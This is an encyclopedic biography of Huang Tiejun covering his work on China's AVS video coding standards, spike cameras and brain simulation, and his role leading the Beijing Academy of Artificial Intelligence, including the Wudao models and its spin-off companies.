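# Huang Tiejun: Peking University computer scientist and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

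## Education, university posts and work on China's video coding standards

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军, born November 1970) is a Chinese computer scientist. He is a professor at Peking University's School of Computer Science and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute that opened in 2018 with backing from the Beijing city and Haidian district governments. He was also BAAI's first president. Before that, he spent about fifteen years working mostly on video, much of it on the Audio Video coding Standard (AVS). AVS refers to both a family of Chinese standards for compressing sound and pictures and the working group that writes them. He has since turned to brain-inspired hardware, especially the spike camera, a sensor whose pixels fire pulses instead of recording frames.

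### Career

Most of the dates below come from two Peking University sources, a CV from about 2012 (*HUANG Tiejun*) and a later biography on his laboratory's website (*Tiejun Huang*).

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1988–1992 | Bachelor's in computer application, at what is now Wuhan University of Technology |
| 1992–1995 | Master's in industrial automation, same university |
| 1995–1998 | Doctorate in pattern recognition and intelligent systems, at what is now Huazhong University of Science and Technology |
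| 1999–2001 | Postdoctoral researcher, Institute of Computing Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 2002–2005 | Associate professor at the Academy's graduate school; deputy director, then director, of its digital media research centre |
| From 2002 | Secretary-general of the AVS working group |
| 2007 (or 2006) | Move to Peking University |
| From 2009 | Full professor; deputy director of the National Engineering Laboratory for Video Technology |
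| February–August 2011 | Visiting professor, Stanford University |
| From 2012 | Task force chair, IEEE 1857 working group |
| Mid-2010s (exact years unclear) | Head of Peking University's Department of Computer Science and Technology |
| From November 2018 | First president of BAAI |
| Now | Chairman of BAAI |

Peking University's pages give different dates for Huang's arrival. His CV gives 2006, while *Huang, Tiejun*, a faculty profile, gives 1 June 2007, after eight years at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Eight years from 1999 is 2007, so the later date is probably right. Two of the pages list his master's degree as computer science, and the third lists it as industrial automation. Another profile, also titled *HUANG Tiejun* and dating from after April 2015, lists his headship of the computer science department.

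Huang's laboratory biography still lists him as president of BAAI, his former post. The Wire China, in a who's who of Chinese AI compiled after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, calls him the former president, but the entry's heading reads "Dean", another translation of the old title.

Huang received a grant from the National Science Fund for Distinguished Young Scholars in 2014, a Chang Jiang distinguished professorship in 2015, and fellowships of the China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence in 2019, all usual honours for a senior Chinese scientist. He also headed China's delegation to MPEG, the international committee behind the codecs that AVS competes with. AVS and the delegation had joined forces at the first AVS meeting, in August 2002, so the same people often worked for both.

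### How a codec compresses video

A video codec compresses video for transmission or storage and restores it for viewing. A high-definition frame of 1920×1080 has about 2.07 million pixels. Each pixel takes 1.5 bytes on average, one for brightness and half a byte for colour, which codecs store more coarsely because the eye sees it less well. At 25 frames a second, uncompressed video takes about 622 million bits a second. A broadcaster might have 6 million bits a second available for the channel, so the codec has to compress the video by roughly 100 to 1.

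AVS and its main international rivals get there in the same four steps.

The encoder first cuts the frame into blocks and predicts each block from pixels that the decoder already has. It can extend the pattern of neighbouring pixels in the same frame, or find a similar patch in another frame and send only a motion vector, a pair of numbers for how far the patch has moved. It then subtracts the prediction from the real block. If the prediction is good, the difference, called the residual, is mostly close to zero.

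Next, a transform rewrites the residual as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth to fine. This typically turns a block of 64 small differences into a few sizeable numbers and many tiny ones.

Quantisation divides each of those numbers by a step size and rounds the result. With a step of 16, the values 103, −22, 7 and 3 become 6, −1, 0 and 0, from which the decoder recovers 96, −16, 0 and 0. Nearly all the loss of quality happens at this stage, and a larger step saves bits but lowers quality.

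The last step is entropy coding, which gives short codes to common symbols and long codes to rare ones. Most of the symbols are zeros by this point, and a long run of zeros takes up very few bits.

The decoder reverses these steps and adds the prediction back. The encoder contains a copy of the decoder, so both predict from the same slightly degraded pictures.

A video coding standard specifies how a decoder must process the bits it receives. Every television that follows the standard therefore uses the same techniques, and anyone with a patent on one of those techniques can charge for every set.

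### Why China wanted its own standard

Chinese manufacturers learned from DVD players how much patent fees could add to a product's cost. Gao Wen, the computer scientist who founded the AVS group, told a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union that a Chinese-made player cost about $30 and that patent fees added about $20, or 40% of the total (*AVS*, 2005). An EE Times report, reposted as *tiring of royalties china* (2011), puts the fees at $15 to $20. Peking University's account of a later AVS prize, *In Setting the National Video Standard, Ma Siwei Goes the Whole Way* (2026), puts them at up to $25.

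Only a small part of the $20 paid for video compression, so a Chinese codec could never have saved all of it. According to the EE Times report, $2.50 per player went to MPEG LA, the consortium that licensed patents on MPEG-2, the codec used on DVDs.

AVS Workgroup's *Advisory Guidelines for Patent Pool License of AVS Standards* (2006) recommended a fee of 1 yuan, about 12 cents, for each consumer device in China, roughly a twentieth of the $2.50 charged for MPEG-2. But MPEG-2 was already an old codec, and AVS was by then competing with H.264, the international standard finished in 2003, whose main patent pool was also cheap. According to the price list in Via LA's *AVC/H.264*, a manufacturer pays nothing on the first 100,000 units a year, 20 cents on each unit up to 5 million and 10 cents on each unit after that. A company making 10 million players a year would have owed about $1.48 million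 for H.264 and about $1.2 million for AVS, a saving that hardly justified a national standard.

The better argument for AVS was its other licensing terms. Its 1 yuan fee covered audio, system software and copy protection as well as video. Broadcasters and content providers paid nothing, whereas the H.264 pool charged free-to-air broadcasters up to $10,000 a year for each market and charged royalties on paid content. H.264 users also could not be sure that one licence was enough, because a second H.264 pool with its own terms appeared in 2004 (CableLabs, 2016).

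AVS tried to settle such questions before anyone shipped a product. A company had to choose its default licensing terms when it joined: free licensing, the common pool, or "reasonable and non-discriminatory" fees. It also had to disclose its patents when it proposed a technique. If two proposals were technically equal, the group could choose between them based on their licensing terms, and if an outside patent holder refused to cooperate, the group would remove the technique. Experts from eight foreign companies, including Microsoft, Nokia and Sony, drafted these rules, and the members accepted them in September 2004. Gao called AVS "a co-design between technology and IPR policy".

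### Three generations

The first generation, AVS1, had a final draft for video in December 2003 and became a national standard in 2006. The AVS Workgroup's *About AVS* reports that in government tests it performed as well as H.264 and was more than twice as efficient as MPEG-2. It was also simpler, and Gao estimated that its main tools added about two-thirds as much to the cost of a device as those of H.264.

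By Peking University's account, AVS did not see wide commercial use until 2012, ten years after the work began. That year the broadcasting regulator approved AVS+, an improved version for television. In March 2014 two ministries set a timetable for broadcasters to adopt it. In November the finance ministry approved nearly 5 billion yuan to convert 2,562 transmitting stations to digital, on the condition that they use AVS+. The state broadcaster, CCTV, used AVS+ for 14 high-definition channels. The state, rather than ordinary market choice, drove adoption, since it wrote the rules, owned the main broadcaster and paid for the transmitters.

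AVS2 became a national standard in 2016, and CCTV uses it for 4K broadcasting. The best measurements are in an overview by Ma, Huang and colleagues (2015), who compared bit rates at equal picture quality. On broadcast material, AVS2 needed 50.3% fewer bits than AVS1 and 0.1% more than HEVC, the international successor to H.264. For ordinary television, these results do not support the claim on the working group's website that AVS2 surpasses HEVC. On surveillance and videoconference footage, however, AVS2 needed 32.1% fewer bits than HEVC. The developers ran these tests themselves on unfinished software, but under conditions similar to those used for HEVC.

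Work on AVS3 began in 2017, aimed mainly at 8K television. CCTV started an 8K test channel using AVS3 in February 2021 and a regular one in January 2022. The group is now looking at neural networks. *Recent Advances of End-to-End Video Coding Technologies for AVS Standard Development* (2026) covers more than two years of work on a neural codec trained end to end, with computation tightly limited so that ordinary devices could run it.

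AVS standards are also published internationally under the name IEEE 1857. In 2012 individual AVS members set up a working group under the IEEE, the engineers' association, and the group published its first video standard in 2013. AVS2 became IEEE 1857.4 and AVS3 became IEEE 1857.10. The IEEE versions give foreign companies a document in English from a body they know. They cover the same technology, and an IEEE number is not evidence that anyone abroad uses it.

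The AVS working group names five countries outside China that the standard has reached: Laos, Thailand, Sri Lanka, Kyrgyzstan and Cuba. Elsewhere H.264 remained the default, and *Unveiling the Future of Human and Machine Coding*, a 2024 survey, calls it the most widely used codec in streaming and in capture devices. AV1, an open codec supported by large internet companies, also took up AVS's best selling point. *Video Coding Based on Ladder Subband Recovery and ResGroup Module* (2025) credits AV1's openness with resolving the patent troubles of HEVC, so a foreign company that wants to escape licensing fees has little reason to choose AVS.

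The main evidence that AVS has spread beyond China comes from Europe. According to the AVS Workgroup's *Chronicles*, the steering committee of DVB, the body behind Europe's digital television standards, approved AVS3 as one of its next-generation codecs in July 2022. Broadcasters may use AVS3 but don't have to. The university's 2026 article mentions AVS equipment on display in Europe, which doesn't show that any channel there broadcasts with it. Gao's stated aim in 2005 was a standard for Chinese broadcasting first and then for the rest of the world, and AVS has achieved the first part but mostly not the second.

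### Huang's part and Gao Wen's

Huang was secretary-general of AVS. The AVS Workgroup's staff list, *Technical Subgroups*, and the 2015 overview both give him that title, and the overview names Gao as chair.

Under the AVS Workgroup's *Constitution of the Audio Video Coding Standard Working Group of China* (2004), the information industry ministry appoints the head of the group, who appoints the secretary-general. The secretary-general handles general management and administers the members' meetings, usually four a year. Subgroup chairs are responsible for drafting and testing, and a resolution needs two-thirds of the official members present. Huang was secretary-general for many years under the head who had appointed him, managing a group of well over a hundred member organisations. He had a seat on the council that plans the standards, but his office gave him no special power over which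 techniques they included.

Sources differ slightly on who founded the group. Peking University's *Gao, Wen* lists Gao as the founder, while Huang's CV lists Huang as a co-founder. Peking University's *推荐 2020 年中国标准创新贡献奖公示* (2020), a nomination of AVS2 for a standards award, ranks Gao first and Huang second among 15 contributors, which is probably the best short summary of their standing.

Huang also did technical work, chiefly on surveillance video. A fixed camera films the same street all day, and an ordinary codec repeatedly uses data to encode that unchanging background. The method he worked on builds a clean picture of the background, for instance by taking the median of each pixel over many frames so that passing cars drop out. The encoder sends that picture once and predicts later frames from it. For blocks that contain a moving object, it can subtract the background first and code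 only the difference. This also identifies the foreground blocks for the decoder, which helps software that tracks people or vehicles.

AVS2's 32.1% saving over HEVC comes from this. The gain is real but smaller than the university advertises. According to Huang's faculty profile, AVS2 doubles HEVC's compression on such footage, but a 32.1% saving is a ratio of about 1.5. Huang's page credits the background method to Huang, while Gao's page credits it to Gao and his team. The two men published on it together, with students and colleagues, so it is safest to credit the group.

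Huang and Gao's association goes back to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Huang had been a postdoc at its Institute of Computing Technology, where Gao still worked in 2005, and both later moved to Peking University. They also co-authored a 2021 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence.

At Peking University, Huang worked at the National Engineering Laboratory for Video Technology, the university's first national engineering laboratory. It grew out of the Institute of Digital Media, which he directed. According to a profile of the institute, *北京大学计算机科学可视化,Institute of Digital Media*, its researchers work on compression and the automatic analysis of images and video, and build chips and systems for both. The laboratory led work on the AVS national standards. Huang became its deputy director in 2009 and is executive deputy director of its successor, the National Engineering Research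 Center for Video and Visual Technology. His research there led to eSur, a system for detecting events in surveillance footage. According to his CV, eSur finished first in a 2012 evaluation organised by the US standards institute NIST, ahead of a joint team from Carnegie Mellon and IBM.

Huang has won three national prizes, all second class, and only one of them is certainly for AVS. The 2010 Science and Technology Progress Award was for a digital library project that came out of the China–US Million Book Project, Huang's main work at the Academy's graduate school. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *2010年度国家科技进步奖评审委员会评审通过项目目录（通用项目）* lists the project as multimedia technology and intelligent services for a library of a million volumes, with Gao third and Huang fourth among ten named contributors. Huang ranked second for the 2012 award in the same category, which a prize list from Tsinghua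 University, a partner in the AVS project, confirms was for the AVS national standard and its industrial use. He ranked first only for his 2017 National Technological Invention Award, but his university biography does not name the invention. Later national prizes for AVS went to projects led by others. Gao's work on ultra-high-definition coding won a first prize in the 2020 invention awards, and Ma Siwei's team won a second prize in 2026.

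## Spike cameras and brain simulation

Every codec in the AVS family starts from frames, the still pictures that make up a video. Huang came to see frames as the problem, a leftover from film that digital sensors never needed. Since about 2015 he has researched a camera without frames and computers that copy the structure of the brain, which he treats as one project. Huang, Yu and Liu (2019), in *Brain-like Machine*, call the camera's chip the "eye" of such a computer.

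### What frames miss

*1000× Faster Camera and Machine Vision with Ordinary Devices* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2022) argues that video loses information both between exposures and during them, when moving objects blur. In the paper's example, a camera takes a frame every 33 milliseconds (30 a second) with a 3-millisecond exposure, so it records nothing for the other 30 milliseconds. A table tennis ball at 100 km/h travels 93 cm from one frame to the next and 8 cm during the exposure. A longer exposure would shorten the gap but blur the ball more.

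Frames are also wasteful, because a camera sending 30 one-megapixel images a second delivers 30 million pixel values whether or not anything has changed. Huang used this example in a June 2026 interview with 智东西, *70分钟深度对话黄铁军*, while discussing the world models BAAI is building for robots. He contrasted the camera with an eye in the dark, which can sense a single photon. The brain should then need to trigger one neuron and whatever follows from it, he said, instead of processing a million pixels. He wants robots to see this way within two or three years, though he acknowledged that work on representing visual signals efficiently has only just begun.

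### How a spike camera works

Each pixel of a spike camera works independently. Light falling on the pixel's photodiode builds up charge, which lowers the photodiode's voltage. When the voltage falls to a threshold, the pixel fires a pulse and resets. The chip reads all the pixels 40,000 times a second and outputs a 1 for each pixel that has fired since the last reading and a 0 for the others.

Bright light fills a pixel quickly and dim light fills it slowly. If the brightness *I* stays roughly constant between two pulses, then

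*I* × Δ*t* = φ, so *I* = φ / Δ*t*

where Δ*t* is the interval between the pulses and φ is the threshold. The interval is therefore inversely proportional to brightness. To get a pixel value, the software divides the top of the brightness scale, *C*, by the interval counted in steps. With *C* = 255, the usual maximum for a digital image, this gives:

| Pixel fires every | Interval | Pulses a second | Pixel value |
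|---|---|---|---|
| step | 25 microseconds | 40,000 | 255 |
| 2nd step | 50 microseconds | 20,000 | 128 |
| 4th step | 100 microseconds | 10,000 | 64 |
| 400th step | 10 milliseconds | 100 | 1 |

Doing this for every pixel at a chosen moment produces a picture of that moment. The method needs only two pulses per pixel, so it keeps up with fast movement. But it is coarse in bright areas, because a single interval can't give any value between 128 and 255. It is also slow in dark areas, and the ball would travel 28 cm before the darkest pixel in the table produced its next pulse.

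The other method counts pulses over a longer window. If a pixel fires *N* times in *w* steps, its value is *C* × *N* / *w*, so 100 pulses in 400 steps again gives 64. Counting allows many more shades and evens out noise, but anything that moves during the window blurs.

Huang and colleagues used a beam splitter to film the same scenes with a spike camera and a conventional one, then scored the pictures on contrast and on a measure of information content. Spike camera pictures scored higher than conventional ones, whether they were reconstructed from the intervals between spikes or by counting spikes. On moving scenes, the information scores were 12.86 for intervals, 13.17 for counting and 11.54 for the conventional camera. These scores are weak evidence of picture quality. Counting scored higher than intervals on moving scenes, even though the paper shows that counting blurs movement, so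 the scores evidently don't measure blur well. Noise can also raise them.

### The difference from event cameras

Event cameras are also modelled on the retina, but their pixels send a signal only when brightness changes by more than a set amount. If both cameras are fixed in front of a parked car, the event camera outputs almost nothing, while the spike camera's pixels keep firing at rates that depend on the car's brightness. The spike camera can therefore supply a full picture at any time, which is hard to recover from a record of changes alone.

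The drawback of the spike camera is the amount of data it produces. The first one has only 100,000 pixels, but at one bit per pixel and 40,000 readings a second it produces 4 billion bits a second. Huang's wasteful million-pixel camera, at 8 bits a pixel, produces 240 million. The spike camera solves the speed problem but increases the waste, and by the standard Huang set in 2026, an event camera is closer to the ideal. His team removes the unneeded pulses later, in software.

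### The first chip and its tests

The chip, VidarOne, has 400×250 pixels and uses about 370 milliwatts. Huang is the first of the paper's 16 authors. According to the 2019 review, the work began in 2015 with detailed models of the fovea, the part of the primate retina that gives the sharpest vision, and produced a working chip by early 2018.

The "1000×" in the paper's title compares 40,000 readings a second with the few dozen frames of an ordinary camera. Each reading is only one bit per pixel, so 40,000 readings contain far less information than 40,000 pictures. Specialised high-speed cameras can already take tens of thousands of frames a second. Huang and colleagues claim that ordinary chip manufacturing can reach such speeds cheaply, but they give no price.

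They also report a dynamic range above 100 decibels, meaning that the brightest light the chip can measure is at least 100,000 times as strong as the dimmest. The full range is useful mainly for still scenes, because a pixel 100,000 times dimmer than one firing at every step would take 2.5 seconds to fire once.

In one demonstration, the camera filmed a table tennis ball moving at about 100 km/h as it landed near a line, clearly enough to show whether it was in. In the other, the team stuck the letters P, K and U on a fan turning 2,400 times a minute, and a laser had to hit whichever letter they chose.

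For the fan, they used a spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons exchange pulses as biological ones do. The first layer blocks pulses that arrive at a steady rhythm, which come from the still background, and passes those whose rhythm changes. Later layers group the remaining pulses into objects, track them, predict their paths and recognise the letters. Using this network, they hit the target with the laser.

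The letters moved at 30 metres a second, 0.75 metres from the camera. According to the paper, the system could therefore follow an object at Mach 100 from a kilometre away. The geometry is right, because such an object would cross the view at a similar angular speed. But with the same lens it would also look over a thousand times smaller than at 0.75 metres, and the chip has few pixels. The paper also claims that the system processes the camera's full stream in real time, but the reported tracking speed is 20,811 steps a second, about half the camera's output rate.

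### Later work and remaining limits

Much of the later research is about getting better pictures from the pulses. *MADSNet* (2026), which uses a spiking network for this, describes the task as ill-posed, meaning that the pulses don't determine a single correct image. Different patterns of light can produce the same ones and zeros, so the software must rely on assumptions about what scenes usually look like.

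*Seeing the Unseen in Low-light Spike Streams* (2025) reports that noise dominates the data in dark, fast scenes and that earlier methods fail on them. Its method gathers the sparse information in the intervals between pulses, then passes the result to a diffusion model, the type of network behind many AI image generators. This improves the pictures, but a diffusion model can fill gaps with plausible detail that was never there, which would matter if a referee used the pictures to judge a line call.

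Higher resolution is difficult because more rows take longer to read. VidarOne reads one row of pixels every 100 nanoseconds, so 250 rows take 25 microseconds. A chip with 1,000 rows, read the same way, would take 100 microseconds, allowing only 10,000 readings a second. Reading several rows at once would restore the speed, but a million pixels at the full rate would produce 40 billion bits a second.

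Researchers have also used spike cameras to estimate depth and motion and to detect objects. *SpikeGrasp* (2025) sets up a benchmark in which a robot must use the output of a pair of spike cameras to work out how to grip an object. This is close to the use Huang described in 2026. The 2022 paper also suggests using spike cameras in phones, surveillance and face recognition, but only as prospects, and it names no product or customer.

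### Copying the brain before understanding it

In the 2019 review, Huang and colleagues make the case for his second line of research. They propose to copy the brain's structure first, then train the copy until it functions like a brain, and only then try to understand it. They reject the common assumption that engineers must understand intelligence before they can build it, because they consider understanding it the harder problem. They cite deep learning as a precedent, since engineers built networks that worked well before anyone could properly explain why.

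By structure they mean the wiring and also the behaviour of individual neurons and synapses, the junctions between neurons. Most artificial networks still use a model neuron from 1943 that is little more than a switch. The review prefers models that fire pulses over time, of which the simplest common one is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ · d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*_rest) + *R* · *I*

Here *u* is the neuron's voltage, *u*_rest is its resting level, *I* is the incoming current, *R* is the resistance, and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When *u* passes a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. A spike camera's pixel works in almost the same way, but its input is light and it has no deliberate leak.

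Even with this simple neuron, the review estimates that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 100 computers the size of Sunway TaihuLight, one of the fastest in the world at the time. One reason is that a neuron sends each pulse to thousands of others, whereas supercomputers are built to move large blocks of data between two points. The review's main example of a better design is SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester with just over a million small processors. Each pulse travels as a tiny packet carrying only the address of the neuron that sent it, and routers look up that address and copy the packet wherever it needs to go. The machine can simulate 1 to 10 billion simple neurons, or 1 to 10% of the number in a human brain.

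The review also discusses whether a brain-like machine could exceed the theoretical limits of ordinary computers, and leaves the question open. Its argument that brains already do so is poor. It claims that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot discover that the endless binary fraction 0.111… equals 1. The review says this takes the human idea of a limit, but proof-checking software routinely handles limits.

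Huang and his co-authors expected a detailed map of the human brain within 20 years, by about 2039. They cited a 2016 workshop that hoped to map the brains of the fruit fly, zebrafish, mouse and marmoset within ten years. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes complete wiring maps of adult fruit flies and nearly finished ones of larval zebrafish, but still calls for cheaper ways to map mammal brains. That progress makes 2039 look optimistic for a human brain map, though AI has already made tracing neurons far cheaper.

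### A simulated worm

*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, is the obvious animal to test the idea on, because it has 302 neurons and biologists published their wiring in 1986. In December 2024 the journal *Nature Computational Science* published BAAIWorm, a simulation of the worm's nervous system, body and surroundings.

Huang's personal role in BAAIWorm is hard to establish. The preprint lists him last of nine authors, a position that often goes to a senior scientist who oversaw the work. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, from Peking University's National Biomedical Imaging Center, credits Ma's team and doesn't mention Huang. BAAIWorm is probably best described as Ma's project, following an approach Huang had argued for.

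The model divides each neuron into segments less than 2 micrometres long and includes 14 types of ion channel, the pores that carry a neuron's electrical currents. The team checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and inferred the settings of the others from neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the connections until activity across the network resembled recordings from living worms. The network drives 96 muscles in a soft body made of 3,341 tetrahedra. As the body moves through a simulated fluid, the concentration of food around it changes, which alters the input to the neurons and therefore the body's next movement.

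The simulated worm moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. When the team removed synapses or the neurons' branches, activity across the network broke down and the worm moved forward less well.

The model matches real neural activity less closely. The team compared how strongly the activity of pairs of neurons rises and falls together in the model and in real neurons. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team had tuned the model's connections to reproduce this kind of activity, so the error measures how well the model fits and is little evidence of whether it can predict anything new.

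According to the university, the model covers all 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number at 136 and list the full network as future work, so the smaller figure is almost certainly right. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, the signalling chemicals that adjust the worm's circuits over seconds to hours. It reproduces one behaviour, while a real worm also learns, sleeps and seeks out a preferred temperature.

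### Whether structure is enough

The worm also shows why many neuroscientists doubt that copying a brain's structure will reproduce its function. Its wiring has been public for almost forty years, but nobody has a complete working copy. According to *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, a wiring map is necessary for simulating a brain but not sufficient. The map doesn't directly show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't follow the routes the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also communicate outside their synapses.

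Huang's 2019 position partly answers this. He expected training to supply what the copied structure lacked, and never proposed copying the wiring alone. The BAAIWorm team did roughly this, tuning the connections that the map left undetermined. But nobody yet knows which details need to be copied, and without a theory the only ways to find out are to copy everything or to proceed by trial and error. That is feasible for a worm, but much harder for a brain with 100 billion neurons whose activity no instrument can record cell by cell.

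Liu, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *From small brains to smart machines*, propose using principles from the worm without copying most of its anatomy. One example is a controller that keeps a car in its lane using 19 artificial neurons, arranged in layers like the worm's, which take their input from an ordinary image-processing network. Deep learning, Huang's own precedent, arguably supports their approach. It succeeded before anyone understood it, but it used the simplified neurons that his review describes as inadequate and did not require a detailed copy of any brain.

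## Founding and leading the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

Huang was president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) for its first five years. The institute opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology transfer convention in Beijing, with China's science minister and the city's mayor present. Deng (2018) writes in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* that BAAI was meant to make Beijing the world's leading centre for AI through basic research, original innovation and attracting talent.

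### Between a university and a company

Beijing already had two institutes of the same kind, one for brain research and one for quantum information. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) lists BAAI as one of four such institutes that the city has established solely for AI. The city and district governments that back BAAI also direct it. Its current president, Wang Zhongyuan, says in 贝壳财经's *AI浪潮录｜王仲远：功成不必在我，智源的朋友遍天下* (2026) that companies that grew out of BAAI also bring in research money, but that its resources are limited. He gave no amounts.

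Huang and Wang both say BAAI's job is to do what universities can't and companies don't want to. Large models are a good example of what universities can't do. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, explained why in a public conversation with Huang in June 2026, reported by 贾 (2026) in *一场关于AI创新与未来的对话*. He said that hardly anyone knew when a project funded by an ordinary research grant failed, but a five-month training run that goes wrong can waste about as much money as blowing up a rocket. Companies can raise that much money, but they usually want a product at the end.

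BAAI's president runs the institute and answers to the council that oversees it. Huang was therefore the chief executive, while the founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, headed the council. Zhang had been chief executive of the software company Kingsoft and had held a senior post at Microsoft, according to Tsinghua University's *Visiting Professor*. BAAI also has an academic committee, whose director is the mathematician E Weinan (Peking University's *E Weinan(Honorary Dean)*).

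Wang told 贝壳财经 that BAAI in its early years was much like OpenAI, a non-profit with a president under a council. OpenAI then became a commercial company, while BAAI stayed a non-profit and let its researchers leave to start companies.

### The Wudao models

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. That year BAAI put most of its money and effort into large models, according to *智源黄铁军：人类与AI就是父母与孩子的关系* (任, 2026). Huang told Wang Jian that researchers in China and abroad were already making progress, but that investing real money took resolve. He thought BAAI had been lucky with the timing. He added that the core technique, training a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one), was much older.

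Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor who was BAAI's vice-president for academic affairs, led the technical work. Yang Zhilin, who later founded the AI company Moonshot, was one of the scientists. Huang committed the institute to the project. It is unclear how much of that decision was his, because he answered to the council, and Zhang was also arguing publicly in 2021 that large models and large computers were the way to AGI.

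BAAI released Wudao 1.0, which 贾 calls China's first very large model system, in March 2021. Wudao 2.0 followed in June with 1.75 trillion parameters, exactly ten times as many as GPT-3. That ratio is misleading, though it is the best-known fact about the model.

A parameter is one of the numbers that a network adjusts during training. GPT-3 is a dense model, so it uses all 175 billion parameters on every token. Wudao 2.0 was a mixture of experts. Some layers of such a model contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the best one or two. The output of the layer for a token *x* is

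*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) · *E*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the chosen experts

where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is what expert *i* computes and *g*ᵢ(*x*) is the weight the router gives it. The other experts do nothing for that token.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has 50 billion shared parameters, which every token uses, and 100 experts with 17 billion parameters each, counted across all layers. The total is 1,750 billion, the same as Wudao 2.0's. If the router picks two experts, each token passes through 50 + 2 × 17 = 84 billion parameters, fewer than half of GPT-3's 175 billion. The computation per token depends on those 84 billion, so this model would need less computation to run than GPT-3 despite being ten times its size.

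The experts that are idle for one token process other tokens, and together they let the model store more than a dense model of 84 billion parameters could. But a dense model with all 1,750 billion parameters would normally be much stronger. A fair comparison with GPT-3 would need the number of parameters used per token, the amount of training text and, above all, test results. Tang presented benchmarks on which Wudao had done better than earlier models. Those are better evidence than size, though developers tend to present the benchmarks that suit them.

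*Trends in Chinas LLMs*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, treats parameter counts as a rough proxy for performance, which is reasonable for dense models of similar design. But the same passage also lists BaGuaLu, another BAAI mixture of experts, at 14.5 trillion parameters. That is about 83 times GPT-3's total, but by itself it is a very weak indicator of how good BaGuaLu was.

In *AI的下一场革命，智源“押注”世界模型* (罗, 2026), Wang, who joined BAAI later and had no part in Wudao, describes the academy as a follower in the era of language models. It was an early follower, though, having committed its money about two years before ChatGPT made large models an obvious investment.

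### The plagiarised survey

In April 2022 the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini found that *A Roadmap for Big Model*, a long survey of the field organised by BAAI, contained plagiarism. In *A Case of Plagarism in Machine Learning Research*, Carlini (2022) wrote that the survey had copied several paragraphs from one of his papers and text from at least a dozen others. He noted the irony that his paper was about removing duplicated text from training data.

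He did not consider it the worst kind of copying, because the survey had not presented another paper's method as its own. Still, copying from more than a dozen papers is hard to explain as one careless paragraph. It reflects badly on BAAI's checks before publication, and Huang was president at the time. There is no good evidence that Huang wrote any of the survey or knew about the copying.

### Companies that came out of BAAI

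Chinese newspapers often call BAAI the "Whampoa Academy" of Chinese AI, after the military school that trained many of the country's twentieth-century generals. They also tend to credit it with "incubating" companies whose ties to it vary considerably.

| Company | Person | Tie to BAAI |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Tang Jie | Led Wudao; Wang names the company as one BAAI incubated |
| ModelBest (面壁智能) | Liu Zhiyuan, co-founder | Worked on BAAI projects; Wang names the company as one BAAI incubated |
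| Galbot (银河通用) | Wang He | Worked on BAAI projects; the company now runs a joint laboratory with BAAI |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin | Scientist on Wudao |
| Shengshu (生数科技) | Zhu Jun | 任 lists him among the founders BAAI trained |

Zhipu and ModelBest can most plausibly be called BAAI spin-offs. In June 2026 Wang said that BAAI had finished exploring language models about two years earlier and had left them to companies like these. But BAAI can't take all the credit, since Zhipu was founded in 2019, before Wudao, and grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory. Liu and Zhu both appeared at BAAI's 2026 conference as Tsinghua academics, so their companies could just as easily be called Tsinghua spin-offs.

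Moonshot is less closely tied to BAAI. 贝壳财经 lists it among the companies BAAI incubated, but the firmest link is that its founder once worked on the Wudao project, which does not make Moonshot a BAAI company.

In May 2025 Huang told the Beijing News that incubating companies was a by-product of BAAI's work, according to a summary on his laboratory's website at Peking University. He said that science needs a flash of genius, while technology needs money, equipment and repeated trial and error. He described BAAI's task as producing original ideas, or going "from 0 to 1", and being the first stop for AI talent in Beijing. He asked who would recognise Beijing as an international centre of innovation if BAAI only repeated what others had done.

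By that standard, Wudao was mostly technology. It added money and computers to an existing method, as Huang more or less acknowledged a year later. BAAI's most important product so far is arguably the people who learned to build large models there and then built better ones elsewhere. Most newspapers mention them first, though Huang may call them a by-product.

### From president to chairman

Wang became president in early 2024, and Huang became chairman of the council, the post Zhang had held at the founding. Only an online directory, labindex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*, gives the month, February. Wang had spent more than six years at Microsoft Research Asia, then worked at Facebook and the Chinese internet companies Meituan and Kuaishou.

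As chairman, Huang leads the body that supervises the president, but he no longer runs the institute. The June 2026 conference fairly reflected how the two men divide the work. Wang, the president, presented the year's research and explained the strategy behind it. Huang discussed the future of AI on stage with Wang Jian, then answered journalists' questions for more than 70 minutes. Wang and the research teams therefore deserve most of the credit for BAAI's work since 2024, even when Huang explains it.

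### The US Entity List

On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations that the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. The department added 80 organisations that day, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). The rule covering BAAI took effect immediately but appeared in the Federal Register on 28 March, so sources give either date.

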